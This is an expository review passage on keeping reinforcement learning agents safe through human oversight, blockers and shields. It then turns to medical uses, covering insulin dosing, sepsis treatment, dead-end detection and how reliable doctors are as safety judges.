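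The agents learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but at that rate the agent would still die about 100 times in every million frames.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had done much worse. It prevented most deaths at first, but later in training the agent behaved in ways the Blocker's training examples did not cover, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They suggest bringing the human overseer back from time to time to label the agent's new behaviour.

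The Blocker also had to stay in place permanently. Even after mastering Pong, the agent attempted the forbidden move about once in 80 episodes, because it kept forgetting the penalty. But the Blocker trained for Pong could be reused with agents of other designs. It prevented every catastrophe by them too, including by one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

### Why watching takes so long

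Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time $C$ as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for each observation, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. The ratio $\rho$ is the number of observations the person has to watch for each catastrophic one. For Pong, the figures were

$$0.8 \text{ seconds} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

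The ratio was this low only because an untrained agent often attempts catastrophic actions. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent this careful would have taken about 110 days without a break, or roughly 330 eight-hour working days. This kind of oversight therefore takes more human time as the agent becomes safer.

Dangers that are hard to reach have the same effect. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge they could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching them would take a year or more. At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years without a break. An agent that learned from fewer frames would need less watching in this game, but it would also learn to avoid danger sooner, which raises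 $\rho$.

The person spends most of this time watching safe behaviour. Saunders and colleagues suggest calling the person back only when the agent approaches something unfamiliar. In some environments, the person would not have to be there, because the program could block an unfamiliar action immediately and send it to them to judge later.

SABRE also leaves doubtful actions to be judged later. Its small test needed roughly 70 labels, whereas watching all 35,000 actions at 0.8 seconds each would have taken nearly eight hours. Unlike a person watching live, SABRE depends on the safety class containing the true rule.

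### Checking every action without a person

Once no human is watching, software has to check each action before the agent takes it. If the agent takes 50 actions a second, the software has at most 20 milliseconds per check. It can use a safety classifier trained on labels, like the Blocker, or a shield that calculates risk from a model of the environment.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates a model-based shield in a small grid world where the agent can slip off a cliff into lava. The shield calculates the risk of every action in every state and uses a threshold to decide which actions to allow. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent learned quickly and rarely fell. Without a shield, it earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

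#### Setting the threshold

A stricter threshold misses fewer dangers but blocks more harmless actions. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a threshold so strict that it blocks many safe actions, then relaxing it until the agent can learn the task. Even if a classifier wrongly blocks only one safe action in 1,000, a robot that acts 50 times a second will be interrupted about every 20 seconds.

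*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) shows the same trade-off with two warning signals, one based on what the robot observes and the other on the actions it generates. Sounding an alarm when either signal crossed its threshold caught every failure but very often produced false alarms. Requiring both signals to cross caught 91 per cent of failures with far fewer false alarms. The researchers preferred the second rule, but it would be a poor choice where a single missed failure could injure someone.

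A designer can limit false alarms without any examples of failure. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its threshold at the highest warning score in 19 successful runs. A new successful run of the same kind has at most a one-in-20 chance of scoring higher than all 19, so the expected false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent. This method places no limit on missed failures, whereas the alarm system of Feldman and colleagues does so by using recorded unsafe states. The evaluation also counts a failure as detected even if the alarm comes after the failure has begun, which may be too late to prevent harm.

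The limit on false alarms can fail too. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses a similar threshold for a two-armed robot and warns that the guarantee does not strictly hold once the hardware wears, the sensors drift or the operator behaves differently.

#### Computing in time

Looking further ahead makes a shield slower. In the diabetes simulations of *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield that predicted the effects of each action increased the running time of a test from 2–11 seconds to 84–434 seconds. Each step represented five minutes of treatment, so a real controller would probably have time for the calculation, but a fast robot might not.

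Strong guarantees can also take too much computation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) considers checking each action by simulating many random outcomes. The researchers could not run enough simulations in a reasonable time to guarantee 99.99 per cent safety at each step. With 5,000 simulations, the guarantee was only about 99.9 per cent. At 50 actions a second, that would allow about a 5 per cent chance of an unsafe action each second. Their method replaces the simulations with an approximate formula.

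#### When the software is unsure

A check also needs a fallback for when it cannot approve an action. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses a shield that works only within a region it has certified as safe. If the agent leaves that region, the program ends the run or resets it. That is easy in a simulator, but a drone cannot be reset in mid-air.

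Calling a person to intervene reintroduces the delay of human reaction time. A robot that acts 50 times a second needs a fallback policy that can keep it safe for at least 50 actions while the person responds, and longer if they first have to work out what is happening.

### Learning from stop signals

When a supervisor presses an emergency stop, the agent also receives a binary label. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes such stops as implicit feedback, because people give them as a side effect of supervising the agent. They take no extra labelling time, but they are less clear than an answer to "Is this action safe?"

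People also intervene when a robot is merely stuck. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to take over when its progress stalled. Their actions were better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. A safety classifier trained on these takeovers would learn to treat slow but harmless behaviour as dangerous. Separate buttons for "dangerous" and "needs help" would avoid some of this confusion.

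Even a correct stop signal doesn't teach the agent its task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a lander that a supervisor stopped whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An existing algorithm, RLIF, learned to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground altogether. Their alternative, RIFT, starts with a policy $\pi_0$ that already knows something about the task, and maximises

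$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probability that the supervisor stops the agent, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's choices differ from those of $\pi_0$, and $\omega$ sets the penalty for that difference. The agent therefore changes its behaviour where a stop is likely and otherwise stays close to its existing policy $\pi_0$.

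Pronovost and colleagues then delayed the stop by a fixed number of steps. The table shows how often each agent completed the task after training:

| Delay | Equivalent at 50 actions a second | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 seconds | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps | 0.16 seconds | 27% | 100% |
| 16 steps | 0.32 seconds | 39% | 99% |
| 32 steps | 0.64 seconds | 1% | 99% |

At 50 actions a second, a delay shorter than an ordinary human reaction time ruined RLIF's performance. RIFT did much better because it did not have to learn the whole task from stop signals, but it depends on a useful starting policy. It hardly improved a starting policy that had learned only from stop signals and succeeded nearly half the time.

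RIFT also tolerated missed stops better than false ones. When the simulated supervisor missed 99 per cent of necessary stops, the agent still succeeded 95 per cent of the time. When false stops interrupted about 99 per cent of otherwise successful episodes, its success rate fell to 61 per cent. A missed stop only weakens the penalty on average, but a false stop ends the episode and prevents the agent from seeing what would have happened next.

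For the safety of a real machine, however, a missed stop is worse than a false one, because a false stop wastes time while a missed stop lets the harm happen. The results show how well an agent can learn from an inattentive supervisor, but they don't show that such a supervisor can protect anyone. The experiments also did not measure how real people react, because the supervisors were programs.

### Finding the fault behind a late stop

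In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had people supervise simulated cars. The supervisors sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw the car making a mistake but waited to see whether it would recover. Zhu and colleagues also expect people to wait longer before intervening as they come to trust an improving policy.

If a driver takes over just before a car hits a tree, the car learns to avoid the tree but not to stay on the road. Labelling every action in the preceding few seconds as unsafe doesn't solve this, because many of them were harmless.

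Zhu and colleagues assume that a person intervenes when the errors in the last $w$ steps add up to more than the person will tolerate:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha$$

The cost $c^*$ measures how bad each action is, and the person intervenes later when the tolerance $\alpha$ is higher. Afterwards, they grade the delay from 1 to 4. Grade 1 means they reacted to a minor mistake, grade 3 means a crash was about to happen, and grade 4 means it was too late to prevent one.

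These grades let the program compare different stretches of driving. Suppose the person intervened at grade 3 during one stretch and didn't intervene during another, when their tolerance was 2. The errors in the first stretch added up to more than 3 and those in the second to no more than 2, so the first must have been worse. The algorithm, LfDI, uses many such comparisons to estimate the cost of individual actions. It also learns from the person's own driving by adding random errors to it and treating larger errors as more costly.

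The table shows how often the trained car left the road, drove on the wrong side or hit another vehicle. The comparison method, HG-DAgger, learns only from what people do after taking control.

| Simulated task | LfDI | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 34% | 85% |
| Roundabout | 24% | 36% |
| Intersection | 40% | 45% |

On the highway, the failure rate rose to 58 per cent when the researchers replaced the person's grades with the experiment's planned delays. People can give the grades after all the driving is over, so a little labelling between episodes can make live interventions much more informative. The results are still far from safe, and the highway task needed more than 2,200 interventions.

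Intervening promptly is better than any correction for delay. Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data with short and long delays, using a simulated walking figure and a scripted expert. The failure rate was about three times as high with long delays.

### Software that takes over from the supervisor

Recent systems for physical robots automate much of the supervisor's work. *UniIntervene++* trains a program to choose repeatedly among three controllers. One is the policy the robot is learning, another steers the robot back towards a successful demonstration, and the third follows a plan written for the task. The program receives the task reward minus a penalty for using either of the last two, so it learns to return control to the robot's own policy as the robot improves. It also occasionally lets the robot work alone to check what it can do.

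The researchers trained one robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, and tested each finished policy in 60 episodes. HIL-SERL relies on a human operator for corrections, while the other three methods automate at least some of them:

| Method | Average success rate | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
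| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The last column does not measure how long a person had to watch. The longest training run, in which the robot moved a ring, took 131 minutes, and a person was in control for 0.3 per cent of the steps. That is about 24 seconds if every step took equally long, but a person had to be ready to take over throughout. People took over mostly in the early stages, when the policy could lead the robot into unsafe states.

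Human and automated help together accounted for 56 per cent of training steps on average. On the ring task, the learned policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent as its success rate rose from zero to 88 per cent. When the researchers removed the controller with the written plan, the robot could not do either of the two tasks they tested. The method therefore replaces much of the operator's work with programming done in advance.

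These systems are mainly meant to save time. *UniIntervene*, the predecessor of UniIntervene++, concludes that slow, unproductive exploration is a bigger problem than catastrophic failure in this kind of training. A program that learns when help improves the task reward may also intervene when safety requires it, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

### Shields built from recorded data

A shield that calculates risk needs to know how likely each action is to lead to each possible result. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate these probabilities from recorded behaviour and allow for the worst error that the data leave plausible. If the recordings contain $N$ examples of an action in a given state, they place a margin on either side of each estimate:

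$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

Here $\delta_T$ is the accepted chance that the true probability lies outside the margin. For each action, the shield uses the worst probabilities within these margins to calculate the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. It allows the action only if this chance is above $1-\theta$.

Suppose an action led directly to an unsafe state in 2 per cent of recorded cases and otherwise led to the target. Let $\delta_T$ be 0.001 and $\theta$ be 0.2. With 100 recorded cases, the margin is about 19.5 percentage points, so the worst plausible risk is 21.5 per cent and the shield blocks the action. With 10,000 cases, the margin shrinks to about 2 points and the shield allows it.

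The agent then uses only permitted actions to look for a better policy than the one that produced the recordings. If an action rarely appears in the data, the agent keeps the old policy's probability of choosing it. The old policy does not have to be safe, because the shield first removes its forbidden actions and divides their probability equally among the permitted ones. All of this happens before the robot moves, and the finished policy contains no forbidden actions, so no check has to run in real time.

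Galesloot and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the unsafe states, which an expert could do with binary labels. They also assume that the designer knows the possible results of each action, but not their probabilities. If every state has a permitted action, the shield is correct with a chosen probability, which was at least 90 per cent in their experiments. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield allows those that come closest, and the guarantee no longer applies.

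The total risk of an episode can also exceed the threshold $\theta$. The threshold limits the risk of each action on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but the agent may instead take further permitted risks at later steps.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The method helped most when there was little data. In the largest task, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of runs with a shield scored better than the average run without one, whatever the amount of data.

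A shield built from a small dataset could be too cautious. On a simulated frozen lake, for example, the agent avoided the holes but never reached its goal. More data removed this problem, but it also narrowed the margins, so the same threshold allowed more actions. In some tasks, the old policy performed worse with a shield built from more data, because the shield no longer blocked some of the policy's harmful actions. A designer therefore has to review the threshold as the recordings accumulate.

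## Medicine

In the drug example, the patient tolerated any dose up to a fixed limit of 65 units, and the doctor always answered correctly. Real treatment rarely meets these conditions. Bennett and colleagues name medicine among the fields that need safe reinforcement learning, but no published study appears to have trained an agent to treat patients by querying clinicians between episodes. The closest work uses simulated patients. For example, *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method for choosing which questions to ask a crowd and tests it on three simulated patients with diabetes.

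For SABRE's guarantee to hold in a hospital, clinicians would have to judge doses that nobody gave. They would also need a fallback that is safe in every state, a way to trace harm to a particular dose, and a record of everything their judgement depends on. Insulin and sepsis treatment test these conditions in different ways.

### Insulin and delayed harm

People with diabetes lack insulin or respond to it too weakly, so glucose builds up in their blood. Injected insulin lowers blood glucose, but too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, a dangerously low level of glucose. Doctors usually aim for 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and count anything below 70 as hypoglycaemia.

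An insulin controller's state can include recent glucose sensor readings, recent meals and the insulin still active in the body. Its action is the next dose. In *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025), the controller uses the last 30 minutes of data to choose a dose every three minutes from 16 options, ranging from 0 to 3 units.

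The obvious safety label is whether glucose falls below 70 mg/dL, which a sensor can report without an expert. But this labels the patient's state, and SABRE needs a label for the dose that led to it, which may have been given hours earlier.

Suppose each unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL in total, spread evenly over four hours, and the patient eats nothing. At noon the reading is 250, and the patient takes 3 units, which would bring it down to 130 by 4 pm. At 1 pm it is still 220, so the patient takes another 2 units:

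| Time | Glucose (mg/dL) | Insulin still active (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 250 | 3.0 |
| 1 pm | 220 | 4.25 |
| 2 pm | 170 | 3.0 |
| 3 pm | 120 | 1.75 |
| 4 pm | 70 | 0.5 |
| 5 pm | 50 | 0 |

Suppose a patient takes a second dose of insulin at 1 pm, while the first is still active, and their blood glucose falls to 70 mg/dL by 4 pm. The second dose was the mistake, but a controller that acts every three minutes makes 60 more decisions before glucose gets that low. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls this build-up of insulin "insulin stacking" and calculates its rewards and costs from a forecast of the next two hours. In this example, a forecast made at 1 pm would end at 3 pm, with glucose still at 120 mg/dL, and would miss the danger.

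An expert could label the second dose unsafe before anyone gave it, but only if they knew about the first dose and how strongly the patient responds to insulin. If each unit lowered glucose by only 25 mg/dL, the same two doses would leave the patient at 125 mg/dL, which is safe. Two patients can therefore have identical readings, meals and doses but need opposite labels. No rule based on those records alone can be right for both, so the safety class can contain the true rule only if the state also includes the patient's insulin sensitivity.

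### How long can insulin stop?

Unlike stopping a cleaning robot, withholding insulin does not always prevent harm, because earlier doses can keep lowering glucose. For example, a patient may have a healthy reading of 120 mg/dL at 3 pm, but the 1.75 units of insulin still active will lower it to 50 unless the patient eats something. Stopping after the first dose, at 1 pm, would have worked because that dose alone would have left the patient at 130. When glucose falls below 60, the shield in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates, such as 15 grams.

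Stopping insulin delivery for too long is also dangerous. *Reinforcement Learning*, a review of glucose management, explains that people with type 1 diabetes cannot survive without external insulin. A pause can prevent an overdose, but glucose then rises, and the controller has to resume treatment before the lack of insulin causes harm.

Withholding only the extra doses is a safer fallback than stopping insulin altogether. In the simulator used by *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, each patient receives a fixed background supply of insulin, and the agent recommends only meals and extra doses. If it recommends nothing, the background supply continues. However, neither fallback would have prevented the low at 5 pm once the patient had taken the second dose.

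Handing control back to a person is another option, but usual care carries risks too. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of an automated system in 26 adults on dialysis. One episode of severe hypoglycaemia occurred during the automated treatment period, while the algorithm was not running.

### Glucose control in simulated patients

Much research on reinforcement learning for insulin dosing uses versions of the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of equations for how glucose and insulin interact in virtual patients. According to *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator as a substitute for animal tests of glucose controllers. That study simulated the human feedback as well as the patients. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*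 says it did not test on real patients because insulin dosing is safety-critical.

A simulator can show what happens when patients differ in ways the agent can't observe. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms and tested them on virtual patients not seen in training. Policies that had met their safety limits during training often broke them with the new patients. This happened across three types of diabetes treatment and three age groups.

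Their remedy was a shield that adapts a forecasting model to each patient's history and predicts the effect of the doses the policy is most likely to choose. It raised patients' time in the target range by 13 to 14 per cent for two of the stronger algorithms. To allow for forecasting errors, the shield acts when the predicted level is below 80 instead of 70.

The shield offers weaker protection than SABRE because it makes a risky dose less likely but doesn't rule it out. It also pauses its forecasts while glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range led to repeated, unnecessary corrections. The policy therefore acts without that check when the patient is already close to hypoglycaemia or in it.

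### Trials with real patients

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed a treatment policy from hospital records and then tested it on patients. They first used the records of 12,981 inpatients with type 2 diabetes to train a model of how glucose responds to treatment. The policy learned by trial and error on this model, so its mistakes during training harmed no patients. It also learned to imitate doctors, which kept its doses within a reasonable range.

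The policy then recommended insulin doses for 16 hospital patients over five days, and doctors adopted 90.2 per cent of its recommendations. Average glucose fell from about 200 mg/dL on the first day to 155 mg/dL on the last. Time in the target range rose from 61.4 to 85.5 per cent. Time below 70 mg/dL stayed at just over 1 per cent, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

The trial had no control group. The patients had come to hospital to get their glucose under control, so they might well have improved under ordinary care. The trial was also far too small to show that severe harm is rare. With no events in 16 patients, the true risk over five days could still be as high as 17 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

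Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial with a control group, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. They randomly assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to insulin doses recommended by an AI system or chosen by senior doctors. Over five days, patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4 per cent of the time in the AI group and 73.6 per cent in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the system was no worse than the doctors, which allowed a shortfall of up to 6 percentage points. Neither group had severe hypoglycaemia. Ying and colleagues do not describe their system as reinforcement learning, so the result supports AI dosing in general rather than reinforcement learning specifically.

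In the trial by Ying and colleagues, doctors reviewed the recommendations on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760. Insulin injections leave time for this check because an agent that plans one day's doses at a time can wait for a doctor's decision before it acts. This protects the current patient as well as later ones. A pump that adjusts insulin every three minutes makes 480 decisions a day, which is too many for a doctor to approve individually.

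Automated insulin pumps already treat patients, but they do not necessarily use reinforcement learning. *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* studied the Cambridge system, which uses *model predictive control* to plan each dose with a model of how the body responds.

A doctor's approval is also an imperfect safety label. Before their trial, Wang and colleagues had endocrinologists review the system's recommendations twice, at least two weeks apart. The share the endocrinologists adopted rose to 77.5 per cent at the second review, which the researchers attribute to growing trust. If so, the doctors' answers depend on how well they know the system, which does not fit SABRE's assumptions about its oracle.

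### Four hazards in sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It often causes dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors raise with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood, but too much fluid or too high a blood pressure can also cause organ failure. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the right balance of fluids and vasopressors is still disputed.

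The AI Clinician is a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients. It divides treatment into four-hour blocks and assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, checked whether its recommendations were safe. Doctors have no agreed standard for treating sepsis and no realistic simulator in which to look for the limits. The researchers therefore used expert opinion and published studies to define four hazards, then counted how often clinicians had chosen them in 984,269 recorded data points:

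| Hazard | Data points at risk | Clinicians chose the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure, but the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid, but no fluid given | 661 | 53.9% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid, but the maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

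These rules form a program that works like a binary safety oracle. It takes a patient's measurements and a proposed treatment, and labels the combination "unsafe" if it matches one of the hazards. The researchers had to consult the experts only once, when drawing up the rules, and the program could then label almost a million decisions without further help from them.

Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for every hazardous decision. Clinicians had made 21,489 such decisions, or 2.2 per cent of the total. Retraining reduced the AI Clinician's hazardous recommendations only from 20,079 to 18,929, which is 12 per cent fewer than the clinicians made.

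SABRE would forbid all of these decisions, which makes sense only if the rules are right. The clinicians' behaviour gives reason to doubt that they are. Clinicians left low blood pressure almost untreated in more than half of the cases at risk. Festor and colleagues found that this happened more often in patients who were less ill by other measures, and suggest that doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. Some patients were probably near the end of life, despite efforts to exclude them. Doctors may deliberately raise blood pressure in others, such as patients with certain kinds of bleeding around the brain.

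A rule that classifies all these choices as unsafe leaves out something that determines the correct answer, just as the cleaning robot's rule does when it considers only the height of objects. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives another example. Electronic records can't capture the fluid a patient loses through the skin and breath, so a system may recommend more fluid when the clinician can see that the patient is already waterlogged.

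Labelling between episodes makes this worse, because an expert who reviews the case afterwards has only the record. The doctor at the bedside might call a dose unsafe and a reviewer might call it safe, even though each judged correctly from the information they had. Adding reviewers would not fix this, because they would all be missing the same information.

### Treatments that lead to a dead end

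A system can learn about danger from records of which patients lived or died, without asking clinicians anything. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, define a medical dead end, the opposite of a viable state, as one from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Their method looks for treatments to avoid and leaves the choice among the others to doctors.

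The method gives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discount for later events. The best total reward that can follow treatment $a$ in state $s$ is therefore the lowest remaining risk of death, with a minus sign in front. Fatemi and colleagues prove that this risk, written here as $r(s,a)$, has three parts:

$$r(s,a) = p_{\text{dead end}} + p_{\text{immediate}} + p_{\text{later}}$$

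Here $p_{\text{dead end}}$ is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead end, $p_{\text{immediate}}$ is the probability that the patient dies immediately, and $p_{\text{later}}$ is the probability that the patient dies later by bad luck despite the best possible care.

They then limit how often a policy $\pi$ may choose the treatment:

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 - r(s,a)$$

If a treatment carries at least an 80 per cent risk of death, the policy may choose it at most 20 per cent of the time. Only a treatment that makes death certain is forbidden outright. This rule is much more permissive than SABRE, though the researchers intend the method to advise doctors rather than act alone.

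They trained one neural network to estimate this risk and a second to estimate the chance of recovery. In theory the two estimates should add up to one, so the second network serves as a check on the first. The data came from 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. For each four-hour period, the records contained 44 measurements and one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The researchers set aside 2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors for testing.

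The method raises a red flag when the estimated risk of death exceeds 25 per cent and the estimated chance of recovery is below 75 per cent. Twenty-four hours before death, it flagged more than 12 per cent of the treatments that non-survivors received, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent. It also identified 2.7 per cent of non-survivors as in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent.

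Because most patients survive, even that low second rate accounts for a large share of the flagged patients. In a test group of this size, the two percentages correspond to about eight non-survivors and five survivors, so roughly two in five of the patients whom the method placed in a dead end survived. Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating a flag as a decision on whether to continue treatment.

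The researchers also looked at 151 patients in the 24 hours before their first flag, counting the looser "yellow" flags. The 77 who survived and the 74 who died had similar estimated risks and organ failure scores until shortly before the flag, when the two groups' values diverged. Doctors had usually given treatments that the networks rated well below the five best of the 25 options. The researchers take this as a sign that safer treatments were available and that some dead ends may be preventable.

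The records don't establish whether treatment caused the deaths. Doctors give stronger treatment to patients who look worse, so a treatment can appear to cause deaths that it merely accompanies. The similar scores before the flag make this explanation less likely, but they cover only what the hospital recorded. The data also place each death at the patient's last recorded moment, which may be when the patient asked for treatment to stop, so the networks could associate death with the withdrawal of care. Fatemi and colleagues leave causation to future work, and they did not test the method at another hospital or ask clinicians to judge its warnings.

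### Why records cannot prove that a new policy is safe

Before using a new policy, researchers usually estimate how well it would have done from records of what doctors did. This is called *off-policy evaluation*. One common method gives each of $n$ recorded hospital stays a weight:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{\pi_b(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}\right) G_i$$

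$G_i$ is the total reward for stay $i$, $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ is the doctors' policy. A stay gets more weight if the doctors acted as the new policy would have. If the new policy always recommends one treatment in each state, any stay in which the doctors departed from that policy even once gets zero weight.

Three days of treatment in four-hour blocks contain 18 decisions. If doctors agreed with the new policy half the time at each decision, they would have followed it throughout in only one stay in $2^{18}$, or about 262,000. A dataset the size of the one Fatemi and colleagues used would probably not contain any such stay. Other methods need fewer exact matches, but they fill the gaps in the data with a model that may be wrong.

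*Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) proposes filling some of the gaps in the data by asking clinicians what would have happened to a patient under a slightly different treatment. This is similar to a SABRE query, except that the clinician gives an expected outcome and the answer is used to evaluate a policy. In toy problems and a medical simulator, the answers improved the evaluation even when some were biased, noisy or missing.

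That result depends on how the evaluation uses the answers. In *CANDOR*, Mandyam, Tang and Yao (2024) point out that imperfect judgements can make an estimate worse than it would be without them. They got the most reliable estimates by using the judgements only to train the model that predicts outcomes. In *APRIL*, Limaye (2025) used judgements from language models instead of clinicians, and these improved most estimates up to a point.

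Even an excellent doctor may not know whether a sepsis treatment is safe. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* notes that some treatment strategies lead to fewer deaths than others, but that the person deciding cannot necessarily know at the time which is better. A doctor can recognise a tenfold overdose but may have no way to know at the bedside whether a moderate dose of fluid will harm a particular patient, and a binary safety query cannot resolve that uncertainty.

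Recent work on sepsis has mostly avoided the problem by keeping policies close to recorded care. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to recognise combinations of patient state and treatment that are well represented in the records. The policy may leave this region only rarely, and it must also keep separate safety costs under set limits, because common treatments can be harmful too. Yan and colleagues estimate from past records that the policy would cut deaths by 78 per cent compared with the doctors' decisions, but no patient received its recommendations.

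Such predictions can weaken at other hospitals. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports an insulin policy whose estimated reward exceeded that of clinicians by 1.29 points in the original test group and by 0.39 in an outside group. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, August 2026) applied offline learning to steroid doses and checked the policy on a second database, but that study too was retrospective. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment only suggests ideas for further testing, and calls for prospective safety studies.

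### How well do doctors recognise an unsafe dose?

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) came close to measuring how well doctors serve as a binary safety oracle. In a simulated ward, 38 intensive care doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses and then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were unsafe, with extreme underdoses or overdoses.

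The researchers asked the doctors how far they agreed with each recommendation and, separately, whether they would stop the treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. The second question distinguished recommendations the doctors considered dangerous from those they merely disagreed with. The doctors would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92 per cent for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes doctors who would only have asked for a senior opinion.

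A single doctor acting as the oracle would therefore have passed 17 per cent of unsafe doses. If errors were independent, a majority of three doctors would still pass about 8 per cent. Requiring all three to accept a dose would cut this to 0.5 per cent but also reject 64 per cent of the safe ones. The figures could be worse for borderline doses, because the researchers chose extreme ones.

These error rates assume that the researchers' own labels were correct. Specialists outside the study had checked that the scenarios were credible, but Festor and colleagues acknowledge that sepsis has no ground truth and that an unusual dose might suit some patients. The doctors also differed widely in what they prescribed before they saw any recommendation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion study of 19 of these doctors, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) found that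 a doctor's fluid dose differed from the group mean by an average of 217 millilitres an hour. For comparison, the maximum dose category in the 2022 study of the AI Clinician was anything over 240 millilitres an hour.

Doctors agree more closely about insulin doses. Wang and colleagues compared the doses chosen by doctors and by a learned policy with those of an expert panel for 40 patients. Senior doctors differed from the panel by an average of 0.95 units, the learned policy by 1.18, and junior doctors by 1.46.

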